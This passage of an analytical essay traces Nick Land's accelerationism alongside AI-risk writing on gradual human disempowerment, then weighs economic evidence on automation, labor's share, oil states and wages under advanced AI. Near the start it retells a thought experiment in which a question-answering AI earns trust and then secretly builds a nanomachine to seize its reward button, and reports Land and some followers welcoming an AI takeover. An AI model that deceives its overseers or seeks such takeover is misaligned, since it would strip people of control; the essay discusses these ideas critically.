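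By the 2010s Land was reading AI risk writers closely and answering them by name. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had described most of the drives that Bostrom later listed, including self-preservation, as hazards for engineers to guard against. Land's post "Against Orthogonality", quoted in the blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, credits Omohundro with these "basic AI drives", but Land considered them the only purposes that a superintelligence would really have. He also reused Yudkowsky's example of Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. In Land's version the pill makes Gandhi much more intelligent and may change his values in ways he can't foresee.

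He took the name of the thesis he was attacking from Bostrom. One of his best-known posts, "Pythia Unbound", responds to an essay in Aeon by the journalist Ross Andersen about Bostrom and his colleagues. *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, a post on the blog kottke.org, quotes the same essay. Andersen relates a thought experiment about an AI that only answers questions and is trained to want people to press a reward button. For a while it gives helpful answers, and people come to trust it. Then somebody asks it to cure a rare disease, and it supplies the design for a virus that is really a tiny machine under its control. The machine turns the Earth into equipment for pressing the button and defending it.

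The story was meant to show that even an AI with no hands could be dangerous. Land took the AI's side, although he hoped it would forget about the button and concentrate on becoming more intelligent. For most of the 1990s, he had taken his examples of rebellious machines from films and novels. Bostrom and his colleagues gave him a more detailed account of how a machine might escape, which they had developed to prevent such an escape.

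### What Stross and e/acc borrowed

Stross certainly borrowed from AI risk writers, since he names the paperclip maximizer in his 2017 talk. He took little beyond better vocabulary, because he had already made the same case with aliens in a 2010 blog post. His novel *Accelerando* (2005) also has an automated economy, Economics 2.0, in which ordinary humans can't compete. The novel came out eleven years before Alexander's essay, which doesn't mention it.

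The founders of effective accelerationism acknowledged Land in a note, but his influence would be clear from their wording alone. The "technocapital singularity" that they want to reach appears in the first sentence of Land's "Meltdown", and they are unlikely to have invented the phrase independently. They kept it but dropped Land's prediction that nothing human would survive.

Some of Land's admirers in San Francisco have also kept the prediction. The profile that Kritik Bakis reposted in March 2026 describes followers who wonder whether to bring on an AI takeover as fast as possible instead of trying to stop it. AI safety researchers had spent two decades explaining how such a takeover might happen, and these followers accept that explanation but hope the takeover happens.

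### Why so few people name the debt

One reason is Land's style. Researchers usually cite a source for a claim, and claims are hard to find in Land's denser writing, where one paragraph can cover voodoo, bacteria and mirrored sunglasses. In *Book review* (2024), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, posting on LessWrong as jessicata, preferred to start with a collection of his later blog posts, as the "Landians" she had met advised. She thought it would be "overly pretentious" to begin with something as academic as *Fanged Noumena*. People on the AI safety side do discuss Land by name, but mostly on forums and with a focus on his plainer writing.

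Land's politics give researchers who want governments to take AI risk seriously another reason to avoid citing him. Prospect noted that by 2017 The Atlantic had traced the alt-right back to the neoreactionary bloggers, and Land was one of them. But I know of nobody who has admitted leaving him out for that reason, and politics can't explain why Kulveit and colleagues also leave out Chiang, whom no reviewer would have found scandalous.

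As ideas spread, people also lose track of their sources. Soon after "Meditations on Moloch" appeared, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford suggested studying the problem there under a more respectable name. Bloggers link to what they have just read, and academics usually cite the closest source at hand that makes the point, as Kulveit and colleagues did when they cited Alexander. The opening note of his essay mentions Land.

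The last explanation is that many of these writers did not take their ideas from each other. Butler wondered in the 1870s whether people would end up serving machines. Drexler, Bostrom and Stross each wrote before Alexander about an economy or a state that could do without people. Anyone who assumes that machines will get cheaper than workers and that companies compete can work out most of the rest of the argument.

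Critics who look for hidden influences tend to find them. Eruditorum Press' *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, an extract from a book whose three main characters are Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Land, finds Marx behind every step of Yarvin's argument. The two men's arguments may have the same structure, but Yarvin is not a Marxist, and the similarity doesn't show what he read.

Scholars who compare old manuscripts use a stricter test. If two copies contain the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied from the other or both used the same source, whereas matching correct text proves nothing. The phrase "technocapital singularity" is odd enough to connect e/acc to Land by a test of this kind. Nothing so peculiar connects Land to the 2025 paper. Its writers may have absorbed his picture of capital from Alexander's blog without knowing it was his, or they may have built their own from Bostrom and the economists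 they cite. They could say which, but readers can't tell from the list of references.

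## Whether they describe the same mechanism

Kulveit and colleagues may have described the same process as Land, even if they never had him in mind. Land, the slow-AI essayists and Alexander agree with them that competition rewards a company for doing without people. These writers disagree about whether the system as a whole has a goal and how much of the process has already happened.

| | Land | The slow-AI essayists | Alexander | Kulveit and colleagues |
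|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process? | Trade and industry speeding each other up | The threat of bankruptcy or a takeover | Decisions that each make a company more profitable | Competition among companies and states, and AI's usefulness to individuals |
| What does it replace? | Human labor, then humanity | Mainly human judgment; for Stross, staff too | Inventors, workers, managers, investors and customers | Human work and thought in the economy, the state and culture |
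| Does the system have goals? | Yes, its own growth, which leads to intelligence | Yes, profit | Each company does, but the economy as a whole has no point | It doesn't need any |
| Does it need AI? | Capital already is one, and builds better ones | No | Yes | Yes, but the AI can be obedient |
| How fast does it go? | Faster and faster, until nobody has time to decide anything | Slowly, over centuries | Not too badly for a couple of years, then dangerously | In small steps, with no timetable |
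| Where does it end? | With nothing human left | With more of the harm companies already do, unless people correct them | With a huge economy that serves nobody | With a permanent loss of human influence, and possibly extinction |

The essayists also differ among themselves. Stross calls corporations hive superorganisms, Leggett thinks the market is the real agent, and Chiang concedes that corporations "don't operate autonomously".

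### The cost of keeping people

Suppose two courier companies each charge $10 to deliver a parcel. Drivers cost them $6 a parcel and everything else costs $3, which leaves a profit of $1. One company replaces its drivers with self-driving vans, which cost $3 a parcel. It can cut its price to $8 and still double its profit per parcel. If the owner of the other company matches that price but keeps her drivers out of loyalty, she loses $1 on every parcel. If she delivers a million parcels a year and has $1 million in savings, she can cover those losses for one year.

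In all four accounts, machines replace human workers. Land described technology as a substitute for people on wages. Stross said in 2017 that companies had relied entirely on human staff for their first century and a half and were now automating very rapidly. Alexander's battery company dismisses its staff because machines are more profitable. Kulveit and colleagues expect people who resist the pressure to replace humans to lose out to people who don't.

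The courier company's owner has every legal right to keep her drivers, but keeping them will ruin her. Leggett extends the point to everyone in a company, "from shop floor to CEO", because anyone who puts something else ahead of the return to shareholders may lose their job. Chiang thinks capitalism also makes managers replace their own idea of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

This can happen even when everyone involved knows what people want. In his reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, Alexander gives the example of Facebook, where all the employees know that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

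In "Meltdown," Land also counted the owner's pleasures as a cost, but the pressure to cut them is weaker than the pressure to replace the drivers. An owner who buys a yacht instead of more vans grows her business more slowly, while the owner who kept her drivers goes broke.

### Steel and robots

In the Slate Star Codex essay on the ascended economy, Alexander imagines two companies that could operate without human customers. One buys steel to make mining robots, and the other buys mining robots to produce steel. He gives no figures, so those below are only illustrative.

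Suppose a robot lasts one year, digs up enough ore in that time for 12 tons of steel, and takes 10 tons of steel to build. If all the steel goes into new robots, then

robots next year = robots this year × 12 ÷ 10

and the loop grows by 20 percent a year. A hundred robots become 120, then 144, and after 20 years there are about 3,800 of them.

At a price of 11 tons of steel per robot, the robot maker gains a ton on each robot it sells, and the mining company gains a ton on each robot it buys. Alexander writes that two such companies could end up covering the universe with steel and mining robots, whether or not anyone else wanted either.

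Of every 12 tons, 10 go to replace the worn-out robot, and what the loop does for people depends on how the owners use the other two. If they make both into bicycles, the loop stays the same size and keeps people supplied with bicycles. If they take one ton, the loop grows by 10 percent a year. It grows by 20 percent only if they take nothing.

Putting the spare steel into robots is accumulation as Land defines it in Urbanomic's *Teleoplexy*, an excerpt from his essay: "diversion of resources from immediate consumption into the enhancement of productive apparatus". But the fisherman who goes hungry while he makes a net does so to eat more fish later. Likewise, an owner who leaves the robots alone for 20 years can then take out 38 times as much steel each year as she could have at the start. A loop that serves no one while it grows may still serve someone later, as long as that person can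 collect the output.

### Buyers and shareholders

Alexander objected to his own story on the grounds that every company's customers and investors ultimately lead back to people. A steel mine that has never had a human customer still exists because somebody wanted a car. A very rich person could pay to set up a closed loop of steel and robots, but Alexander couldn't see why anyone would want to.

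He calls the people at the end of the chain of investors the "stockholders of last resort", and adds in brackets, "is this right?"

It is right about how companies start, but customers and shareholders are tied to a company in different ways. Customers matter to the steel mine only while it needs their money, and it stops needing their money once the robot maker buys all its steel. Shareholders have a claim on the two spare tons whether or not the mine needs shareholders.

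The difference matters when machines direct much of an economy's spending. Suppose people direct 70 of every 100 units spent and machines the other 30. Human-directed spending grows by 3 percent a year, and machine-directed spending by 20 percent, like the steel loop.

| Year | Directed by people | Directed by machines | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| 5 | 81 | 75 | 52% |
| 10 | 94 | 186 | 34% |
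| 15 | 109 | 462 | 19% |
| 20 | 126 | 1,150 | 10% |

Machines begin to direct most of the spending during the sixth year. After 20 years, human-directed spending has risen by 81 percent but is only about a tenth of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They want researchers to track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital, and to measure how much AI systems spend without supervision.

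But machines can direct money that people own. If software runs a pension fund for retired teachers, the teachers still own whatever it buys, and the fund can pay them instead of reinvesting. If the owners of the machines took out half of the growth every year, machine-directed spending would grow by 10 percent a year and reach only about 202. The human share would then be about 39 percent, even before counting what the owners bought with their payments. The 10 percent human share in the table therefore depends on owners rarely taking payments.

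Alexander also imagines what happens if they do collect. An economy that has spread across the galaxy might still belong to a few billion people, so rich that they order drinking water from glaciers on Pluto. That would be absurdly wasteful, but human wishes would still direct the economy.

### How a loop could break free

To escape human control altogether, the steel and robot companies would have to get everything they need without selling to people. Real mining robots also need computer chips and electricity. If the chipmaker needs money to pay its engineers, the steel company has to sell some steel to a buyer who has money, and that chain of sales leads back to people. The companies can do without human customers only when the chipmaker and the power company are also automated and can use what the steel and robot companies produce.

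Andrew Critch, who came up with the production web story with Stuart Russell, expects this to happen across whole industries. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he gives a 50 percent chance that humanity gradually hands over the Earth to AI and dies out as a result, on top of other risks. He thinks this would probably involve automating enough industries to sustain an economy without humans. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the 2040s. These are his personal estimates, and Kulveit and colleagues don't adopt them.

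The owners' claim would also have to fail. It might fade along the chain of slightly unhelpful companies that Alexander described. If each of the hundred companies delivered 98 percent of what the next one needed, and the losses multiplied, only about 13 percent would be left at the end. However, a company that gets the wrong steel can change suppliers, which corrects many errors before they build up.

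Alexander's example of a pointless business shows why who owns a business should be considered separately from how useful it is. In 2016, people were considering spending millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to travel between the two markets. Alexander isn't sure whose needs that serves. The platforms would have had human owners, the traders, who would have kept the profits, but they wouldn't have been much use to anybody else.

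A more serious possibility is a company with no human owner. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. He isn't worried, because a charity with 0.1 percent of the money would have only 0.1 percent of the influence. But if the charity reinvested everything at 20 percent a year while the rest of the economy grew by 3 percent, it would own more than half of all wealth after about 45 years. No real fund could keep that up, since its returns would fall as it ran out of good investments and others copied it. Still, a small fund with no human owner can gain a much larger share of wealth if it saves while people spend.

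Ownerless organizations already exist. Danish law allows a foundation to own a company without anybody owning the foundation, and one of these controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. People on the foundation's board decide what to do with the money, so its capital hasn't escaped human control. It would come closer to escaping if software replaced the board.

Governments could shut such a thing down if they could find it. Alexander thinks a programmer could already write an automated version of Uber that takes payment in bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. The police could arrest the programmer, but to get rid of the service they would have to arrest every driver and passenger. Even so, the company would not be fully free of human control, because it would still depend on its customers and would close as soon as people stopped wanting rides.

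A complete escape therefore requires closed supply chains, no owner who can collect, and nobody able to switch the machines off. It is much harder to reach than the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The few million rich owners whom Alexander's reader Graeme had in mind could collect every spare ton while everybody else had no income and no influence. An economy can close to most people long before it closes to everyone. (Whether even those owners could keep hold of their property is another matter.)

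### Growth without intelligence

The steel loop fits Land's account of capital almost perfectly. In his 2017 introduction to accelerationism, Land says that the circuit shows "ever greater autonomy" as it closes, and that it "grows in order to grow". The two companies would fit this description even if their robots never became cleverer, so Land needs a further reason to think that growth leads to intelligence.

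Competition between loops could supply one. Suppose a rival builds a planning computer into each robot, which raises the steel needed per robot from 10 tons to 10.5. The original loop grows by 20 percent a year, so the rival grows faster only if each of its robots digs more than 12.6 tons (10.5 × 1.2). If they dig 13.5 tons, the rival grows by about 29 percent a year and overtakes the original loop. If they dig 12.5, it grows by only 19 percent and falls behind. Competition therefore favors intelligence only when it increases a robot's output by a larger percentage than it increases the steel needed to build one.

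Investing in AI often does pay at present, which is why companies spend so much on it, and this counts in Land's favor. But whether it pays depends on what computers cost and what they can do, so it doesn't show that capital is heading toward a particular end. Kulveit and colleagues don't need that claim, because they argue only that individuals and institutions will follow "their local incentives". Their prediction would still come true if the machines that replaced people were mediocre and had no plans. Evidence that companies are replacing workers therefore supports both theories, but it doesn't support Land's further claim that capital is heading toward a particular end.

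The two theories also disagree about the role of governments. For Land, the state belongs to the Human Security System and fights on the human side until it loses. Kulveit and colleagues think it can change sides, since a government gains from replacing its tax officials and soldiers for much the same reasons that a courier company gains from replacing its drivers. Their account fits better with governments that are buying autonomous weapons and helping to pay for chip factories, because Land's explains why a state would resist capital but not why it would replace people with machines as companies do.

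### Already misaligned, or fairly aligned

The essayists think the damage has already begun. In his 2017 talk, Stross grouped carmakers with oil companies, road builders and accident insurers as one "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem" that kills about one and a quarter million people a year. It works a little like the steel loop, except that people buy the cars. More cars create demand for more roads, which lead to more car sales.

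Kulveit and colleagues call today's institutions "fairly aligned", meaning that these institutions broadly give people what they want. The car industry fits both this description and the essayists': it causes an appalling number of deaths, but most drivers would still rather have a car. The essayists judge companies by what a decent person would do in their position, while Kulveit and colleagues compare today's companies with what companies might become if they no longer needed people.

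AI may add something new even though it resembles corporations. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but that it would be strange to conclude that nobody will ever build one.

Leggett comes closest to combining the two views. He writes that the market machine places no value on human welfare or human life "except where these prove necessary" for a return on capital. The 2025 argument depends entirely on that exception, which Leggett mentions only briefly. It covers every company that needs healthy workers or customers with wages to spend. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the exception has done people a great deal of good, and automation will narrow it.

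The blog post on Quiet Babylon suggests that profit diverged from human welfare earlier, when capitalism went "feral" and began to reshape the planet to suit itself. If this had happened because companies no longer needed people's work, workers' share of income should already have fallen a long way. Kulveit and colleagues report that this share has hardly changed in the United States for more than a century, so the cause must have been something else. The post points to corporate money in politics.

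If the essayists are right, a country that got corporate money out of politics would have better-behaved companies, with or without AI. Kulveit and colleagues would expect the same improvement, but would also expect it to become harder to sustain as the country's companies and government stopped needing its people.

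## Whether human labor is what keeps economies and states serving people

That expectation depends on the labor tether, the claim that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. A testable version is that if a ruler or company comes to need people less, and nothing else changes, it will spend less on them and take less notice of what they want. If a government found so much oil that it no longer had to tax anyone, but kept treating its citizens as well as before for several generations, that would cast serious doubt on the claim.

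### Taxpayers and soldiers

The sociologist Charles Tilly supplied the history, most fully in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990). European rulers were nearly always at war or preparing for one, and they needed more money and men than they had. Their subjects could provide both, but they could also hide their grain, riot or desert. So rulers had to bargain, and over the centuries they granted parliaments, courts, pensions and eventually votes in return. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England needed taxes to fund a war in Flanders, and his opponents made him confirm Magna Carta and promise to levy no more such taxes without the "common assent" of the realm.

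Tilly also described rulers who did not need to make this bargain. Many states that became independent in the twentieth century got weapons and money from a foreign patron, so their armies became powerful without conceding much to the population.

Russia is a difficult case for the claim that states serve people because they need human labor. The tsars needed peasants for food, taxes and soldiers as badly as any western king did, but they secured all three by helping landlords tie the peasants to the land. American slaveholders also depended almost completely on the people they enslaved. Being needed therefore gives people leverage only if they can withhold what the ruler or employer needs.

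The evidence is better where a government needs willing soldiers. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments raised taxes on the rich most sharply when they drafted mass armies, and that extending the vote made much less difference.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply this reasoning to AI. They think powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten an organization's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that relies on income tax gains from good schools because educated workers earn more. Silicon Valley companies have done their engineers' laundry because engineers were hard to replace.

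AI that can do nearly all work would remove the first reason. Drago and Laine compare it to oil, which takes a lot of capital to extract, belongs to a few owners and brings in money without much help from the population. They expect AI to be worse because it won't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials an oil state still needs. They argue that even if parents always want human teachers, a government with nothing to gain from educated citizens has no incentive to fund the schools.

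Drago says on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies won't necessarily stop caring about people if they lose the incentive to. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, mainly argues that society as a whole would have less reason to care about humans. A note was added to correct readers who thought the essay was mainly about inequality between people.

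Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of the Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75 percent from oil. They write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts look like these. But Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree and treat their people very differently, so the measure can show that a state needs its people less, but not that it neglects them.

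### States that live on oil

Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani's collection *The Rentier State* (1987) made the oil state a standard topic in political science. A rentier state lives mainly on payments from abroad for something, usually oil, that few of its citizens help to produce. Luciani put the threshold at about 40 percent of government revenue. He and Beblawi expected such governments to be generous, because they could hand out jobs and subsidies without collecting taxes. They also expected citizens who paid no taxes to have little ground to demand a say in government. Other political scientists expected citizens to lose the benefits as well, since a small elite could live off the oil and ignore everyone else.

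Some states with large incomes from natural resources have served their people much better than others. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

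Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in some oil-rich states to rulers' fear of being overthrown. In data from around the world, they found that movements seeking to overthrow the central government led to better welfare in oil-rich countries but not in oil-poor ones. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970, during a Marxist rebellion in the province of Dhofar, and used welfare to win people over. He didn't need Omanis' labor or taxes, but he did need them not to join the rebels.

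Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) is the best-known study of whether oil makes countries less democratic. Ross scored 113 countries from 0 to 10 for democracy between 1971 and 1997. After he allowed for income and several other differences, countries whose economies relied more on oil exports scored lower five years later, by about half a point for each standard deviation of oil dependence. He found some support for two explanations, that low taxes and generous spending kept people quiet and that oil paid for soldiers and police.

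Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that countries with oil may differ from the rest for reasons unrelated to oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, wasn't a democracy before anyone drilled there. So they compared each country with its own past, using data on up to 168 countries from 1800 to 2006. They found that governments didn't become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many tests they became somewhat more democratic.

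Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil's effect changed during this long period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the oil money. Then governments nationalized the industry and the money went to rulers, and from about 1980 oil did hold back democracy in Haber and Menaldo's own data. This fits well with the idea that rulers serve people because they depend on their taxes, since a ruler can do without taxpayers only once he has the oil money himself. But Andersen and Ross chose the dividing line after seeing Haber and Menaldo's result, so their finding is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been.

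Norway discovered its first big oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after all its adults had won the vote. It has since saved about $2 trillion in a fund, or more than $350,000 per citizen, and the government's own rule limits spending to about 3 percent of the fund a year. Norwegian voters already controlled the state when oil was found, and they kept control of the oil. However, Norwegians still work and pay high taxes, so their government has always depended on them.

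The Gulf monarchies are harder to reconcile with the view that labor is what makes states serve people. In Qatar, foreigners are nearly nine-tenths of the population and do almost all the work in private companies. Until 2020 they needed their employer's permission to change jobs. Qatari citizens, whose labor the economy could easily do without, get free health care and mostly work for the government. The ruling family wants its citizens' loyalty and can't replace them the way employers can replace migrants, by sending them home and hiring others.

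### Votes and schools

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in western Europe extended the vote to prevent revolution. A government could promise poor relief and withdraw it once the unrest ended, but a vote was much harder to take back. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck tested this argument on Britain's Great Reform Act of 1832. Shortly before it passed, farm laborers had rioted across southern England, and places close to the riots became more likely to elect reformers to Parliament. Part of the unrest was the smashing of threshing machines that had taken the laborers' winter work. The laborers could frighten people even as their labor was losing value, although the Act itself gave most of them nothing.

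The history of schooling is less flattering to states than Drago and Laine's account suggests. For *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Agustina Paglayan assembled data on 109 countries over about 200 years and found that states typically began to control primary schooling almost a century before democratization. In three-quarters of the countries that democratized, most children had access to a primary school before democracy, and on average democratization raised enrollment little or not at all. In later work she argues that rulers built many of these schools to produce obedient subjects, often after a rebellion scared them. After Chile's civil war of 1859, for example, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled.

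If Paglayan is right, rulers can invest in people for selfish reasons that have little to do with what those people will earn. A government might keep paying for schools long after it stopped needing skilled workers, if it still feared disorder and had no cheaper way to prevent it. AI may become that cheaper way, since it can watch a population more closely than teachers can.

### What workers receive

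Kulveit and colleagues claim that labor's share of US income has stayed near 60 percent for over a century, but the database they cite goes back only to 1950. In a narrower official series, which covers businesses outside farming, labor's share was 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the third quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). On a different measure, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of all US income that quarter, and 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which they make up less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

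Labor's share falls when output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output per hour rose by 2.4 percent and real hourly pay by 0.7 percent.

An analyst quoted in Fortune (2026) blames automation for the decline in labor's share, while GDN Online says the decline has lasted decades and lists weaker unions and globalization among its causes. The timing suggests that these older causes explain most of it. The yearly changes in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply that the share was about 54.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024, so nearly 10 of the 11 percentage points were lost before AI agents were in wide use. The last point and a half was lost about twice as fast as the rest, as would be expected if AI were contributing, though two years is a short time to judge by.

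Studies of AI's effect on employment have had mixed results. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for millions of Americans. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official pay records, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 1 percent. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment hadn't risen noticeably among Americans in the most exposed jobs, but that companies seemed to be hiring fewer young people for those jobs.

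These results are compatible if companies stop recruiting before they start firing, which is the order Drago and Laine predicted. The two 2025 studies mostly cover people using chatbots, so they provide little evidence about agents that work alone for a day. In the third quarter of 2026, American business output grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent with no change in hours worked, according to official figures.

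### Two models of wages under advanced AI

Kulveit and colleagues adapted their model of rising and then collapsing wages from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The original model divides work into small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task that needs less than a certain amount of computing, and that amount rises over time. Wages rise at first because finished goods need some of every task.

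Suppose an economy has *K* units of machinery and *L* units of labor, and that a unit of either does an automated task equally well. Labor stays scarce until

share of tasks that machines can do = *K* ÷ (*K* + *L*)

After that, some workers have to compete directly with machines, and this sets the wage for everybody. With four units of machinery and one of labor, the turning point is 80 percent. If tasks are fairly hard to substitute for one another (an elasticity of one half), the model gives these figures:

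| Tasks machines can do | Output | Total wages | Workers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.6 | 80% |
| 60% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 64% |
| 70% | 4.7 | 2.0 | 42% |
| 80% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 100% | 5.0 | 1.0 | 20% |

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages more than double as automation spreads, then lose the whole gain by the time 80 percent of tasks are automated, even though people are still indispensable for the rest. Building more machinery helps workers. With nine units of machinery for each unit of labor, the gain would not disappear completely until 90 percent of tasks were automated. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation.

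What happens to wages depends on assumptions nobody can check yet. If human tasks can be arbitrarily difficult, and enough of them are very difficult, wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse however much people save. Korinek and Suh simulate full automation within 20 years and within five. They also simulate a burst of automation that later slows, and in that case wages collapse and then recover. Societies could reserve some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep wages growing.

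Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more cheerful about pay. He assumes that AI can do any job given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Eventually machines do all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and running science, though people may keep jobs in hospitality or the arts. An hour of human work is then worth whatever it would cost to replace with computing. Wages stop growing with the economy, and in the long run labor's share can't exceed

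human work measured in computing power ÷ all computing power, including that human work

which shrinks toward zero as people add data centers. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and all the world's computers about 10²¹. Even on the lower figure, eight billion brains still outdo the computers by a factor of about 80,000. But he also cites an estimate that computers could one day reach 10⁵⁴, and against that all human thought would hardly register.

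He nevertheless shows that total wages can't fall below their level before AI, because if they did, a group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI, produce what they used to and be better off. The proof fails if the zone needs land or energy that the AI economy can outbid it for, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of both. The proof also measures from a starting point with no computing power. Wages in the table above likewise end no lower than they began, at 1.0, but workers who had earned 2.6 would see that as a collapse, so the two models disagree less than their summaries suggest.

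Restrepo's most important result for this question is that workers could lose their leverage without losing pay. Today, he writes, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse." Suppose human work had shrunk to 1 percent of output while wages stayed where they are now. A general strike would then reduce output by 1 percent, less than an ordinary recession does, so no government would need to negotiate with workers.

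### Living on capital

The usual reply is that people who own capital don't have to work. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its earnings, or paying a universal income. Owning capital is more ambitious because it is supposed to give people control as well as money.

In the LessWrong post *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Beren Millidge compares human owners in an AI economy to the landed aristocrats of the past. Before the industrial revolution, aristocrats owned most of the capital and dominated politics, so they were ideally placed to own the factories too. Within a century or two, they were minor players at best. Much of the growth was in new companies that an outsider could hardly have picked in advance, and their founders often needed little outside money. Managers also knew far more about a business than its investors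 did, and Millidge expects AI managers to have an even greater advantage.

Millidge adds that the original owners' share must shrink if even 1 percent of the value goes to newcomers, because the newcomers reinvest it. The speed depends on how much newcomers get. If they take 1 percent of each year's growth in an economy growing by 20 percent a year, the original owners still have half of everything after 400 years. If they take half the growth, the owners are down to half in eight years. Millidge thinks incumbents today probably keep less than 50 percent of the value, so his argument is strong if that guess is right and weak if newcomers get only a small share.

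One reader objected that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich. England's history supports both him and Millidge, since the old families stayed comfortable but stopped running the country. Landowners made up more than half of Britain's richest men until about 1880, a century after the first factories. Cheap American grain then began to ruin their rents, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over laws. Yet under 1 percent of the population still owns over half of England's land, according to an estimate by Guy Shrubsole reported in La Vie des idées' *The Oligarchs Charter*. Companies, oligarchs and bankers now hold as much of the land as the aristocracy and gentry do.

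Another reader found a bigger difference between the two cases. Industrialists had their own interests, while an AI system that reliably worked for its owner wouldn't build up a rival fortune. An aristocracy whose managers and workers were all devoted to enriching it might never have declined. Millidge's comparison therefore holds only if some AI systems act for themselves, which he recommends preventing.

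Most people couldn't follow this plan at present anyway. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5 percent of the country's wealth.

### Living on transfers

Retired people already live largely without wages, and rich countries spend more on public pensions than on schools. That is good evidence that a state can look after people whose labor it doesn't need. But pensioners vote and have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves, so nobody knows how secure pensions would be in a country with no workers.

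Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision. Voters have kept the dividend going, but they can't count on its size. Alaskans could still earn a living while they contested the cut. Recipients with no other income would be in a weaker position, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

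The form of the payment may matter as much as the amount. Claassen (2021), in *Property and Political Power*, argues that property gives its owner political power only if the owner can invest it as capital. Someone who receives $2,000 a month and spends it on rent and food has no such power, while someone with shares that yield the same income can sell them or vote them against management. Giving people shares would therefore preserve more of their leverage than sending them checks, provided they didn't have to sell the shares to pay rent.

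Millidge expects human political power to outlast human economic power, and thinks growing welfare states will probably pass much of the surplus on to people. Drago and Laine expect governments to lose interest in welfare once it no longer brings a return. The record of oil states doesn't settle this, because their governments still needed at least some people to stay loyal. But it suggests that citizens do better if they control the state before the oil money arrives, as Norwegians did.

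### A safeguard or a drag

Land accepts that capital depends on human labor, but dislikes that dependence. In the "Meltdown" passage on wage costs, he treats workers' pay as an expense that capital cuts as it matures. Kulveit and colleagues think the same expense gives a company a reason to keep its workers alive and well. Both assume that capital's need for people is the main restraint on it, and that AI will end that need.

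If labor's share of income fell to 20 percent and stayed there for a generation, while courts, elections and public services worked as well as before, people would have kept their hold on institutions by some other means, such as law or the vote. Kulveit and colleagues would have been wrong about what protects people, and Land about how easily capital escapes human control. If wages instead kept pace with the economy as AI spread, that would count against Land's forecast that capital outgrows people. It would also make Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 warning less urgent, without disproving their claim that institutions serve people because they need human labor.

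So far the United States offers only a limited test of whether governments serve people because they depend on their labor. Labor's share of income was already falling in the first two decades of this century, yet government transfers grew from about 8 percent of Americans' income in 1970 to about 18 percent in 2022. A tight link between labor's share and government support would predict the opposite. But income and payroll taxes still supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, mostly from people's pay, so the government depends on workers' earnings almost as much as ever.

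## Whether a future without humans in charge would be a loss

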